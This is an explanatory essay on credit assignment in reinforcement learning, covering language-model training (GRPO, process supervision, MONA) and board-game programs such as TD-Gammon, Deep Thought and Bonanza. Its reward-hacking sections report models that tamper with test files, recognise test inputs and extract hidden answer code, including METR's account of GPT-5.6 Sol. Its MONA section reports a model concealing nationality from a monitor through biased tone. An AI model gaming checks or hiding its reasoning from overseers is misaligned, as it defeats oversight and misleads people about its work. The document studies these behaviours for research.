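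*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) trained the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero on 32 questions per step, sampling a group of 16 answers to each. For mathematics, a rule compared the final answer with the known one, and for programming contest problems, the system ran the code on prepared test cases. A second rule, with equal weight in the reward, checked that the model had put its reasoning and its answer inside the required markers. To restrain the updates, DeepSeek capped how much a single batch could change the probability of an answer and penalized the model for drifting too far from a reference copy, which was replaced every 400 steps.

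### One number for thousands of tokens

DeepSeek-R1-Zero received a single reward for each answer, which could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and later twice that. Mishra and colleagues prove that, as a result, the decisive step and the filler within an answer get identical credit, which they call a fundamental failure of credit assignment.

"Noise" would be a fairer word than "failure", because the derivation starts from an estimator that is right on average. Over many attempts, a stock phrase that appears equally often in right and wrong answers has its probability raised about as much as lowered, while a step that appears mostly in right answers becomes more likely overall. In any one group, though, a useless digression that happened to appear in the only correct answer gets a large boost.

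Estimating the chance of success partway through a response can reduce the noise. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment in language models, describes a method called VinePPO that stops at an intermediate point, samples several continuations from there, and uses their average reward as the baseline for the next token. Suppose a model drops a minus sign in line four, and continuations sampled before that line succeed 60% of the time, while those sampled after it succeed 5% of the time. The final reward is 0, so the lines up to and including the slip get an advantage of about −0.6, while the sound lines after it get only −0.05. The three correct lines before the slip still get the same penalty as the slip, and the method has to generate extra continuations at every point it evaluates. Process supervision, which gives feedback on each step, addresses the same problem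 more directly.

### When every attempt earns the same reward

If all sixteen answers are wrong, their average reward is 0 and so is every advantage. Every advantage is also 0 if all sixteen are right, because each answer's reward equals the average. In either case, the question contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update, however much computing time the answers took.

Researchers call a reward sparse if the learner rarely receives an informative one, and on hard questions this can delay learning for a long time. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will fail all sixteen attempts in a group about 85% of the time. With groups of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, it will still fail every attempt 53% of the time. If the model would never solve the problem, a larger group doesn't help. In behaviour cloning, by contrast, the expert's choice has its largest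 effect when the model considers it very unlikely.

Questions on which every answer earns the full reward cause the same problem later in training. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that their share grows as the model improves, which shrinks the useful part of each batch. Questions on which every answer is wrong may do more harm. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared checkpoints from different training methods and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of these questions and relative test performance. This doesn't establish that the wasted questions caused the poor performance, since a weaker model would also fail more questions.

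DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, deals with the waste by keeping only questions with at least one right and one wrong answer in the group, a rule that *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) adopts. This makes each batch more informative, but it doesn't help the model learn from the hardest questions because, as *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, DAPO filters them out when no attempt succeeds.

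Learning from results therefore depends on exploration, which means trying choices that currently look inferior. In the three-move game, a program that samples from its policy plays A 28% of the time, so it will soon have results for A. The drawback is that it also plays C 21% of the time. A language model explores by picking tokens with some randomness, and if its sampled answers are nearly identical, comparing them provides very little training signal. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) identifies this lack of variety as a cause of stagnation. *Reasoning Curriculum* drops the penalty for drifting from the reference model to encourage exploration.

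Reinforcing what has already worked can also narrow the search. Suppose a problem has a common solution and a rare, more elegant one, and a group of sampled answers contains only the common one. Training makes the common solution more likely. Because all the probabilities must add up to 1, the rare solution may become less likely even though it never failed. *F-GRPO* (2026) analyses this shift in probability between sampled and unsampled answers.

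### When the measured result is not the wanted one

In checkers, the rules define a win, so the program's reward is nearly the same as the designers' aim. A program that repairs software is usually rewarded for passing tests, and code can pass the tests without repairing anything. This is an example of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not want. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) points out that the policy gradient formula contains only the reward, so training reinforces a hack just as it would a real solution. Known hacks include altering the tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs, and finding the official fix in a part of the project's history that the designers forgot to remove.

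METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, encountered this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR was measuring the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

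The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. Counting them as failures gave about 11 hours, discarding them gave 71, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The results are evidence about the model's behaviour in a test, and METR did not investigate what in its training produced the cheating. It also noted that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Still, a training system that rewarded every passed test would count these attempts as successes.

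*DeepSeek-R1* describes using a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two responses a judge would prefer, for general questions with no checkable answer. As training against it continued, the reward rose while the language model's performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, and it avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks.

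*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) separates the reward from the real aim more cleanly in a controlled experiment. The model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It can edit both the puzzle file and the test file, so it can solve the puzzle or tamper with either file. The reward depended on whether the test passed. The researchers separately checked whether the model had solved the original puzzle, but did not use the result in training.

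Of eight language models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to tamper. The others got better at solving the puzzle, even though the loophole was always available. The researchers then trained the models that had not tampered on about 15,600 demonstrations by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which contained tampering, before starting reinforcement learning. These models tampered very little at first, but most soon began to do it more. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tampered in 96% of its final test answers, while Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero. In the models where tampering spread, the ability to solve the puzzle without tampering stalled or fell.

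The experiment used small models and an artificial puzzle with an unusually convenient loophole, so the percentages don't carry over to larger systems. But because the researchers tracked both measures during training, it shows that rewarding results can turn a rare habit into the usual one. The habit came from the demonstrations. The researchers had kept only those that passed the test, but this didn't remove the tampered solutions because they passed too.

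## What feedback on each decision gains over feedback at the end

A program that learns from an expert's moves doesn't have to work out which moves led to the result, a problem called credit assignment. The expert's moves also contain more information than the result and are easier to learn from, though both of these advantages have limits. Feedback on single steps may also make cheating harder, depending on how the training uses it.

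### Counting the bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and learning which of n equally likely things happened gives log₂ n bits. In a chess position with about 35 legal moves, an expert's choice carries at most log₂ 35 bits, or about 5.13. Forty such choices in a game carry at most about 205 bits. The game's result can be a win, a loss or a draw, so it carries at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6, however long the game lasted.

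The expert's moves carry much less information than their limit because his 35 legal moves are practically never equally likely. If the opponent takes his queen, he will usually recapture, and a program that already expects this learns almost nothing from seeing it. If the program can narrow each of his choices to two equally likely moves, it gets only 40 bits from the game instead of 205. The result usually carries less than its limit too. If a strong player wins 80% of his games against some opponent, draws 15% and loses 5%, the average result carries about 0.9 bits.

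The number of bits of information in each game also shrinks as the program improves. With base-2 logarithms, the cross-entropy loss measures in bits how improbable the expert's move was under the program's predictions. As the loss falls, each new game by the same experts provides less new information.

Some of the information in an expert's moves has nothing to do with good play. If a master always chooses the same one of two equally good openings, a program trained on his games will learn that preference too. The result of a game contains very little information, but all of it concerns what the player is trying to achieve.

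Counting bits per game also leaves out the cost of getting the games. A master's time is expensive, while a program can play a thousand games against itself and collect up to 1,600 bits from the results. For language models, results are often less informative than in games. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit, and if a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, each attempt yields about 0.08 bits on average.

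### Order and exact value

One evaluation function can give estimates closer to the true values than another and still rank the alternatives in the wrong order. *Reinforcement Learning From State and Temporal Differences* (Weaver and Baxter, 1999) illustrates this with two positions and two sets of estimates.

| | Better position | Worse position | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 10 | 5 | |
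| Closer estimates | 7 | 8 | Wrong |
| Looser estimates | 15 | 0 | Right |

The more accurate estimates, each off by 3, rank the wrong position higher. The less accurate ones are each off by 5, but their errors widen the gap between the two positions' estimated values, so the right position ranks higher.

Accuracy does limit the loss, since the chosen move can be worse than the best one by at most twice the largest error in the estimates. With errors of up to 3, the loss is at most 6, while with errors of up to 5 it could be 10 in some other position. Still, many decisions are between moves of nearly equal value, and a program that learns only from values has to be extremely accurate to get those right.

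Weaver and Baxter also found that temporal-difference learning can take a program that begins with the best policy and train it into a worse one. (Their paper is dated 14 September 1999 and was a technical report at the Australian National University that May, but it went online only in December 2025.) Their smallest example has two positions, A and B, and two possible moves. One move leads to A with probability 0.8 and to B with probability 0.2, and the other reverses these odds. The program earns a reward of 1 only when it goes from B to B, so it should always choose the move that favours B. If a reward counts half as much with each step of delay, A is worth 0.64 under this policy and B is worth 1.44.

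The program describes each position by a single feature, which is 2 in A and 1 in B. With a weight of w, it scores A at 2w and B at w, so it ranks B higher only if w is negative. But a negative w makes both scores negative, while both true values are positive. TD(1) minimizes squared error, counting each position by how often it comes up, and converges to w = 0.88. In a run that starts from w = −10, the average squared error drops from about 190 to 0.5, and the program switches from ranking B higher to ranking A higher. If it then acted on its new scores, its average reward per move would fall from 0.64 to 0.04.

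One expert choice would have prevented this. If the expert prefers B to A, then w·(1 − 2) > 0, so w must be negative. The example is contrived, though. With a constant as a second feature, the program could have fitted both values exactly and ranked B above A.

Weaver and Baxter tested whether the effect also occurred outside artificial examples by training backgammon networks through self-play. In about half the runs, the win rate against a benchmark program called PUBEVAL rose, dropped noticeably and then recovered. They took a network from the middle of such a drop, let it keep playing unchanged, and applied the temporal-difference updates to a copy that learned from those games without playing in them. The copy's win rate fell from 0.46 to 0.30. They estimated its prediction error by playing out 2,000 positions 200 times each. The error rose at first, then fell by half while the win rate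 was still falling.

This was a single run with λ = 0, and the drop was less pronounced with a smaller learning rate or a larger λ. In ordinary self-play it was also temporary, since the networks ended up winning about 80% of their games with or without the drop. Better prediction can make play worse for a while in a real game, but backgammon programs evidently recover.

Weaver and Baxter's remedy doesn't need an expert. Their method, STD(λ), is for problems with at most two possible next positions at each turn. It applies temporal-difference corrections to the difference in score between the position the player reached and the one it could have reached instead. In the two-position example, w settles near −0.98 from any starting point. They also tested the method on a simulated acrobot, a two-link robot that swings from a bar. They trained TD(1) and STD(1) on the behavior of the same reasonable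 controller, which earned a total discounted reward of about 24.4. TD(1) learned the opposite policy, worth 0.4, while STD(1) learned the controller's own policy.

So a program can also learn to rank alternatives from rewards. But STD(λ) learns partly from the choices of the player it watches, because its target weights the value of each option by how often the player took it. If the player strongly prefers the wrong option, STD(λ) can learn the same mistake. The proof that the method never makes a policy worse covers only the two-position case.

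### The Towers of Hanoi experiment

Utgoff and Clouse used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle to try to measure how much stronger an expert's preference is than a correction from later estimates. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solutions take 7 moves with three disks, 15 with four and 31 with five.

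The three programs use the same kind of search and the same evaluation function, a weighted sum of yes-or-no features such as whether the largest disk is on the goal peg. The search keeps a list of positions it has found but not yet explored, and expands the one with the lowest estimated distance from the solution by generating the positions one move further on. T1, the outcome learner, is given only the solution's distance, which is 0. After each expansion it takes the lowest estimate among the new positions, adds 1 for the move, and shifts its estimate for the expanded position a tenth of the way toward that sum. S1, the expert-preference learner, is trained by an expert program that uses brute-force search to find the optimal move and selects which position on the list to expand. S1 corrects its weights wherever they rank another position ahead of the expert's choice.

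I1 combines the two by making T1's corrections throughout and querying the expert only when its last estimate was off by more than 0.9. The expert therefore guides most of the early training and gradually drops out as the estimates improve.

| Program | Measure | 3 disks | 4 disks | 5 disks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 (outcomes) | Weight adjustments | 1,308 | 10,301 | not given |
| | Training runs | 107 | 496 | not given |
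| | Expert queries | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Solved optimally | yes | yes | no, weights cycled |
| | Expansions after training | 8 | 16 | 56 |
| S1 (expert preferences) | Weight adjustments | 5 | 9 | 11 |
| | Training runs | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| | Expert queries | 7 | 30 | 31 |
| | Solved optimally | yes | yes | yes |
| | Expansions after training | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| I1 (both) | Weight adjustments | 35 | 131 | 409 |
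| | Training runs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | Expert queries | 6 | 14 | 24 |
| | Solved optimally | yes | yes | yes |
| | Expansions after training | 8 | 16 | 32 |

With four disks, the outcome learner, T1, needed more than a thousand times as many adjustments as the expert-preference learner, S1. Some of that gap comes from step size, since T1 removed a tenth of each error and S1 removed all of it. Step size does not explain T1's failure with five disks, where its weights cycled. T1 had to learn every position's exact distance from the solution, and no weighted sum of these features can give that. According to Utgoff and Clouse, the features can't express the complete order of the positions either. S1 succeeded anyway, presumably because it only had to rank the positions that came up during its search.

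The adjustments also take less effort than queries to the expert. S1 asked the expert for every move of every training run, which accounts for its 7, 30 and 31 queries. With five disks, I1 made seven fewer queries but about 400 more adjustments. That trade is worthwhile if the expert is a person, and it also gives the program a chance to correct the expert's mistakes later. However, Utgoff and Clouse point out that if the estimates temporarily get worse, the program consults the expert again and may lose an improvement it was about to make.

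The experiment was tiny. Each program trained on a single puzzle until it could solve that same puzzle, and the expert was perfect. The result supports the claim that preferences are a much stronger signal per correction, but the ratio of a thousand to one is specific to this puzzle and these features.

### Judging a step without prescribing it

An expert's move shows the learner what to choose at a single decision. A teacher can judge a single decision without saying what the choice should have been. Suppose a pupil solves a quadratic equation by completing the square, while the textbook uses the formula. Behaviour cloning on the textbook would make the pupil's method less likely. A teacher who checks the work line by line would accept the method and mark only errors, such as a dropped minus sign.

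In process supervision, the learner writes its own solution and gets feedback on each step. A right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit, so marking every line of a twenty-line solution gives up to twenty bits. That is much less than a written demonstration can contain, but checking only the final answer gives at most one bit and doesn't show where the mistake is.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made an early comparison of the two in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Feedback on results was enough to get the final answers right and needed fewer labels, but feedback on steps helped when the reasoning also had to be right. Their rule of thumb was to give feedback on results when the result can be checked reliably and completely, and on steps otherwise.

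Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found stronger support for feedback on each step. They trained process reward models, networks that judge each step of a solution, and used them to pick the best of many candidate solutions. To compare kinds of feedback directly, they trained several judges on the same solutions, with between 1 and 200 per problem, and varied only the labels. A large process reward model replaced the human labellers. At every amount of data, judges trained on its step labels beat those trained on its verdicts about whole solutions, and both beat judges trained on a check of the final answer. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the gain over outcome supervision at about 8%.

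Checking final answers does badly partly because some solutions reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. Lightman and colleagues thought that their test problems, from a collection called MATH, arguably exaggerated this weakness and therefore the advantage of checking each step. They considered the large model's verdicts on whole solutions the fairer baseline. Their comparison also covers only judges that choose among finished solutions, not the use of step labels to train the model that writes the solutions.

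### Where the comparison stands in 2026

Much recent work is about where the labels should come from. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes human annotation as accurate but slow, costly and hard to scale, especially in mathematics, which requires expert annotators. A popular substitute, which Math-Shepherd introduced in 2023, is to label each step by the success rate of continuations sampled from it, much as VinePPO sets its baselines. These labels cost less than human annotation, but they measure the model's chance of success after a step, which is not quite the same as whether the step is correct. A sound step toward a difficult proof may score badly because the model can't finish the proof.

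*LeanPRM* (2026) trains a judge of ordinary mathematical prose using labels from Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses no step labels. Its model reasons about a solution, marks each step, and then predicts whether the whole solution is correct. The reward depends only on that prediction, but checking the steps properly makes the prediction more accurate, so training also improves the checking. With 3,200 labelled solutions, a model of 4 billion parameters scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in worked solutions. It scored higher than every other trained step judge in the comparison and a prompted Claude-4.7-Opus, but lower than OpenAI's older o1-mini.

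Theory also suggests that step labels matter less than people thought. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about the data, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to factors that are polynomial in the length of the sequence. This addresses the usual worry about outcomes, which is that the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length, so no dataset can cover them. The paper suggests that any gap in practice probably comes from the algorithms. However, the result is less reassuring in practice than in theory. A polynomial factor can be the square of the length, which is 10,000 for a solution of a hundred steps, and the assumptions require data that already cover good choices, which a model that has never solved a problem does not have.

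A small experiment still found a large gap between the two kinds of feedback. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (July 2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on school mathematics problems. The model solved 53.75% of the test problems when trained with a reward for the final answer, and 63.73% when trained with a reward for its steps. With a mixture of the two rewards, it solved 61.10% when steps had 90% of the weight, but only 49.30% when they had 10%, which was worse than with the final-answer reward alone.

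The ten-point gap is weaker evidence for process supervision than it looks. The program counted a step as correct if its calculation matched one in the reference solution, so the model was partly rewarded for imitation. The program also added the step scores into a single score for the whole answer, so GRPO still gave every token in the answer the same credit. The gap may instead have come from questions where all five sampled answers were wrong, because their step scores could still differ and give the model something to learn from.

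The reasoning did not improve along with the answers, either. The paper's results show the opposite of the abstract's claim that the step reward led to more valid reasoning. On a sample of 45 questions, 22% of the solutions by the model trained only on steps were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the model trained on answers and 60% for the 90% mixture. The step-trained model was also the most verbose, despite a penalty for excessive length. It was rewarded for correct small calculations and produced many of them.

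A learned judge of steps, called a process reward model, can have the same faults as any other reward model. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that process reward models bring back problems that automatic checks had removed for final answers, because they are opaque and open to gaming. It proposes automatic checks of individual steps instead. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that existing process reward models typically failed on problems harder than those in the two standard collections. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that poor labels can distort conclusions about how well a model reasons.

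Uesato and colleagues' rule of thumb has therefore held up fairly well. If a program can check the answer reliably, rewarding the answer is simple, and it is hard to do better at the same cost. The case for judging each step is strongest when no such check exists, but then the main problem is the quality of the judge.

### MONA: approval without hindsight

Step-by-step feedback often doesn't prevent reward hacking, even though a judge examines everything the model does. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, a step earns credit for its own reward and for all the rewards that come later. A model can therefore learn to take a step that looks harmless to the judge but sets up a later cheat. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *MONA* and call it multi-step reward hacking.

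In one test environment, a language model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code, which the system scores on those tests. A second model checks whether each test is correct, but not whether the tests cover the problem. The reward for correct tests has a tenth of the weight of the reward for the code. As an invented example, suppose thorough and trivial tests are equally correct and both earn 0.09. If the model's code passes 70% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones, the total rewards are 0.79 and 1.09, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours the trivial tests.

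MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, cuts the connection between the two steps. Each step gets credit only for

immediate reward + the overseer's approval of the step

and nothing that happens afterwards changes that credit. In the example, both sets of tests earn 0.09, so the model has no reason to prefer the trivial ones. The planning has to come from the overseer, who can be a person or another model and who estimates how useful the step will be later on. The overseer doesn't have to notice the cheat or even think of it. It is enough that a trivial test doesn't look any more useful than a thorough one.

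Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning using the same rewards, and varied only whether earlier steps got credit for later rewards. In the programming environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash learned to write trivial tests under ordinary reinforcement learning, and its code did badly on better, held-out tests. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but wrote better code. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer, which they admit may have affected what it explored.

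Another environment tested whether a model would hide its reasoning. The model first rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, with a monitor watching, and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model never mentioned nationality, but it learned to describe English applicants more negatively than Welsh ones and to base its decisions on that tone. When the researchers switched only the nationality, its score dropped sharply. The MONA model did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and the switch did not affect its score.

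The monitor does not fully explain this behavior. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid the information in its tone. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training began.

The overseer's approval must not depend on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues tried an overseer that let a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision, then approved or disapproved of the summary according to the result. The hidden signals came back, because a slanted summary led the frozen copy to the profitable decision. This rules out labels like Math-Shepherd's, which are the easiest step feedback to get but come from the success of sampled continuations.

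MONA reduces performance because the model can only learn plans whose value the overseer can foresee. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, known as move 37, that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. They presented the method as preparation for systems whose plans people can't follow, and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025 because developers could still detect and patch cheating in those.

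Feedback on each decision is less restrictive than imitation, however. Farquhar and colleagues consider an overseer who rates each action by estimating how well an expert would do if he took over afterwards. They prove that a model that optimises this approval perfectly does at least as well as the expert from every position. The model takes the action the expert would rate highest on reflection, even when his habit would be to do something else.

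The method also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. The programming model could still write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, and any model could still learn to flatter its overseer. A model can also find the first half of a longer cheat by chance, if that half looks good by itself. Designers must therefore choose steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate, but smaller steps leave more of the planning to the overseer.

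The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode once it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) works from the published data, in which an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning cheated in 91.5% of episodes. The MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9% of episodes, but it had an ideal overseer, whose approval was calculated from a policy that already behaved correctly.

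Heath replaced the ideal overseer with a classifier trained on examples, which is closer to what a developer would have. His best agent never cheated either, but it did the intended task in only 11.9% of episodes. He mostly ran each setting once. He also trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so it may have needed more training. In that case, as he points out, the absence of cheating is not very informative, because an agent that fails at nearly everything will also fail to block the camera.

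## Agreement with experts and strength of play in board games

Researchers often judge a program trained on expert moves by its agreement rate, the share of positions in which it picks the expert's move, because they can measure this quickly on positions from old games. Measuring strength takes hundreds or thousands of new games. A program's agreement rate may not reflect its strength. A program that matches a master on 95 moves out of 100 will still lose to him if it gives away its queen on one of the other five. One that matches him on only 40 is his equal if its other moves are as good as his. Programmers have collected evidence since the 1980s on how closely agreement and strength are linked in practice.

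### Two backgammon programs by one author

Gerald Tesauro built two strong backgammon programs, one that learned from expert moves and one that learned from outcomes. The first, Neurogammon, was based on the comparison networks he had trained in 1988, and it won the backgammon championship at the 1989 International Computer Olympiad. The second, TD-Gammon, used temporal-difference learning on games against itself. Its network estimates each side's chances of winning an ordinary game or a gammon, which counts double, and the program uses these estimates to choose moves for both sides. The network's weights are random at first, and early games can last several thousand moves instead of the usual 50 or 60.

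The fairest comparison is in Tesauro's 1992 paper *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, where the self-taught networks and those trained on expert moves were given only the number of checkers on each point of the board. The best self-taught network won 66.2% of its games against Gammontool, Tesauro's usual benchmark, and the best network trained on expert moves won 59.4%. The self-taught network won 55% of the 10,000 games the two played against each other. It also matched Neurogammon, which had the advantage of hand-made features describing concepts that experts use.

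The two kinds of network had the same input but were trained on different numbers of games. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that the best self-taught network trained on 200,000 games. Tesauro had recorded only 400 games for his 1988 networks. The comparison therefore shows what each method achieved with the amount of data realistically available to it.

TD-Gammon proper added Neurogammon's features to the self-taught network and became much stronger than either Neurogammon or that network. Version 1.0 lost 13 points in 51 games against leading human players, or about a quarter of a point per game. Version 2.0 lost 7 points in 38 games, and version 2.1 lost a single point in 40 games against the former world champion Bill Robertie. Version 2.0 had more training but also a short search, so learning from results doesn't account for all of the later improvement.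 Because backgammon uses dice, a few dozen games also leave a wide margin of error.

TD-Gammon learned to estimate the values of positions from the results of games. Its estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, and master play requires finer distinctions than that, but it still ranked moves in the right order. Tesauro's explanation is that the moves available in a position lead to very similar boards, so the network misjudges them all by about the same amount and the errors cancel when the moves are compared.

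The expert moves also contained errors that adding more expert moves would not have corrected. Tesauro observed that backgammon experts had come to reject many beliefs they had once held almost unanimously. For about 30 years, nearly all of them had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", which leaves a single checker exposed on a valuable point in the hope that the opponent will miss it. TD-Gammon instead moved one of the two checkers at the far end of the board. In 1992 Robertie published an analysis in which the program had played out both moves many times, and its own move did better. A few top players tried the new move and won tournaments with it, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared.

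The analysis alone would have been partly circular, since TD-Gammon was evaluating a play it had itself suggested, but the tournament results gave some independent support. A perfect imitator of the masters of 1990 would have slotted on all of these rolls, so its rate of agreement with experts would have fallen from close to 100% in 1990 to close to zero in 1995 without any change in its play.

### Deep Thought and the last few matching moves

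The builders of the chess machine Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, tried to raise its agreement with experts and observed the effect on its play. Andreas Nowatzyk wrote their tuning program in 1988 and described it from memory twelve years later. Ablett reposted the description on a forum for chess programmers, in *Deep Thought's eval tuning program*.

The team treated the winner's moves in 868 grandmaster games as the expert moves, leaving out the first few moves of each opening. For every legal move in the remaining positions, Deep Thought searched three plies deep (a ply is one move by one side), extended the search until pending captures were over, and recorded the features of the board at the end of the best line. The tuning program then fitted about 100 weights by least squares, minimizing the total squared difference between scores and targets.

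Nobody knew the correct scores, so Nowatzyk used the program's own scores as targets and shifted them slightly. He raised the target for the winner's move and lowered the targets for the alternatives, by amounts that summed to zero. If there were 20 legal moves, for example, he could add 19 units for the winner's move and subtract 1 from each of the other 19. He refitted the weights and repeated the process until the number of matching moves stopped rising.

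Deep Thought agreed with the grandmasters more often but did not really play better. The team concluded that matching the grandmasters and playing well were "not really the same thing". Making the shift depend on the size of the error helped somewhat. One version used smaller shifts for larger errors, on the theory that a large error probably came from a concept missing from the evaluation function, and that forcing the weights to correct it would cause damage elsewhere. The scores of good and bad moves also drew closer together during tuning. The program then matched more moves and played slightly better, but more erratically, so Nowatzyk added a correction that kept the scores apart.

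The best weights usually appeared after 10 to 15 rounds of tuning, while agreement peaked after 20 to 30. One likely reason is overfitting, in which a program learns chance features of its training data. Nowatzyk thought that 868 games were too few for so many weights, and he mentions no separate set of games for testing. The later rounds may have improved agreement with those games without improving agreement with grandmasters in general. Deep Thought also searched at least nine plies in real games, so the weights that best matched masters' choices in a three-ply search were not necessarily the best for play.

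Gomboc, Marsland and Buro (2004), in *Evaluation Function Tuning via Ordinal Correlation*, suspected they had seen the same effect. They tuned 11 weights of Crafty, a strong open-source chess program, to agree with human annotators' verdicts, from "white is winning" to "black is winning", on 32,768 positions. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of positions that the program and the annotators order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs.

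In the first experiment, all the weights started at an arbitrary value of 50. Tau rose from 0.27 to 0.39 over 600 rounds of tuning. At the start, Crafty with these weights scored 5.8% against Crafty with its original weights. It scored 56.7% after 300 rounds and 49.2% after 600, but each match had only 60 games, so the late decline could be luck. Longer matches of 400 games gave 51.0% after 300 rounds, 44.6% after 500 and 49.5% after 600, which suggests that the last 300 rounds did not improve play and may have weakened it.

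The second experiment started from Crafty's own weights, which its author had adjusted by hand for years. Tau had been a good guide to playing strength when the weights were bad, but here it rose from 0.42 to 0.51 while the tuned program's score fell as low as 34.2%. Most of the drop came from two king-safety weights, which together made the program guard its own king very carefully and ignore its opponent's. When Gomboc and colleagues held those two weights fixed, the tuned program played about as well as the original.

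### Bonanza: comparing positions after a search

The shogi program Bonanza provides the best evidence that closer agreement with experts tends to go with stronger play. Shogi is a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. Hoki and Kaneko (2014), in *Large-Scale Optimization for Evaluation Functions with Minimax Search*, tuned Bonanza to agree with expert moves, and in their experiments the program usually played better when it agreed with experts more often.

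Like Deep Thought's team, they compared the positions at the end of a short search. Suppose a move captures a knight but lets the opponent immediately take a more valuable piece in return. The move looks excellent on the board right after the capture, so a program that compared those boards would have to lower its value for knights to match the master's decision not to play it. If the program first plays out the exchange, the loss is already on the board and the weights don't have to account for it.

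For each legal move, Bonanza searches one ply plus any captures that follow, assuming best play by both sides, and takes the score of the final position. Call this score s. Training then reduces the sum, over all the rejected moves in all the training positions, of

T(s(expert's move) − s(rejected move)), where T(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(a·x))

When the constant a is 0.0273 and a pawn is worth about 120 points, the penalty for one rejected move compares with the two-move cross-entropy loss as follows.

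| Lead of the expert's move | Bonanza's penalty | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| +100 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| −100 | 0.94 | 2.79 |
| −500 | 1.00 | 13.65 |

Each of Bonanza's penalties is at most 1, so their sum is close to the number of rejected moves that the program ranks above the expert's. Anantharaman, a member of the Deep Thought team, had also set out to maximise agreement with master moves. Unlike a plain count, Bonanza's penalty has a slope that training can follow, but the slope is almost zero when the expert's move is 500 points behind. An expert move that the program badly underrates therefore hardly affects the weights, much as in Nowatzyk's version, which made smaller shifts for larger errors. Under cross-entropy, the same move would have nearly the maximum effect on the weights.

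After each round of searches, the program moves every weight up or down by the smallest possible step, or leaves it alone, and repeats this 32 times. It then searches again, because the new weights can change which line of play is best. To keep the weights in bounds, the program holds the sum of the piece values fixed and applies a small penalty to every other weight for differing from zero.

Hoki and Kaneko trained evaluation functions on 47,566 games, which contained about 4.5 million expert moves and 82 rejected alternatives for each. They kept another 1,000 games for testing. The largest function had more than forty million weights, most of them for combinations of a king's square with the squares of two other pieces. It picked the expert's move in 37% of the test positions, the highest rate of any function they tried.

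Their clearest result on strength came from a much smaller function, with about 61,000 weights. It played against a 2008 version of GPS Shogi, whose weights were mostly tuned by hand, and both sides examined the same number of positions per move. The share of games it won rose from 11.2% to 59.4% during training. When trained with a later form of Tesauro's comparison method, the same function agreed less often with the experts and never won more than 19.5% of its games. The largest function won about 80% of its games against a version of Bonanza that lacked the combinations of a king and two other pieces.

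They also measured the link between agreement and strength directly. They trained a version with only 13 piece values from 444 random starting settings and had the trained versions play each other. The correlation between the final penalty and playing strength was −0.60, so the versions that fit the experts' moves better tended to win. In 78 runs with training searches one ply deeper, the correlation was −0.86.

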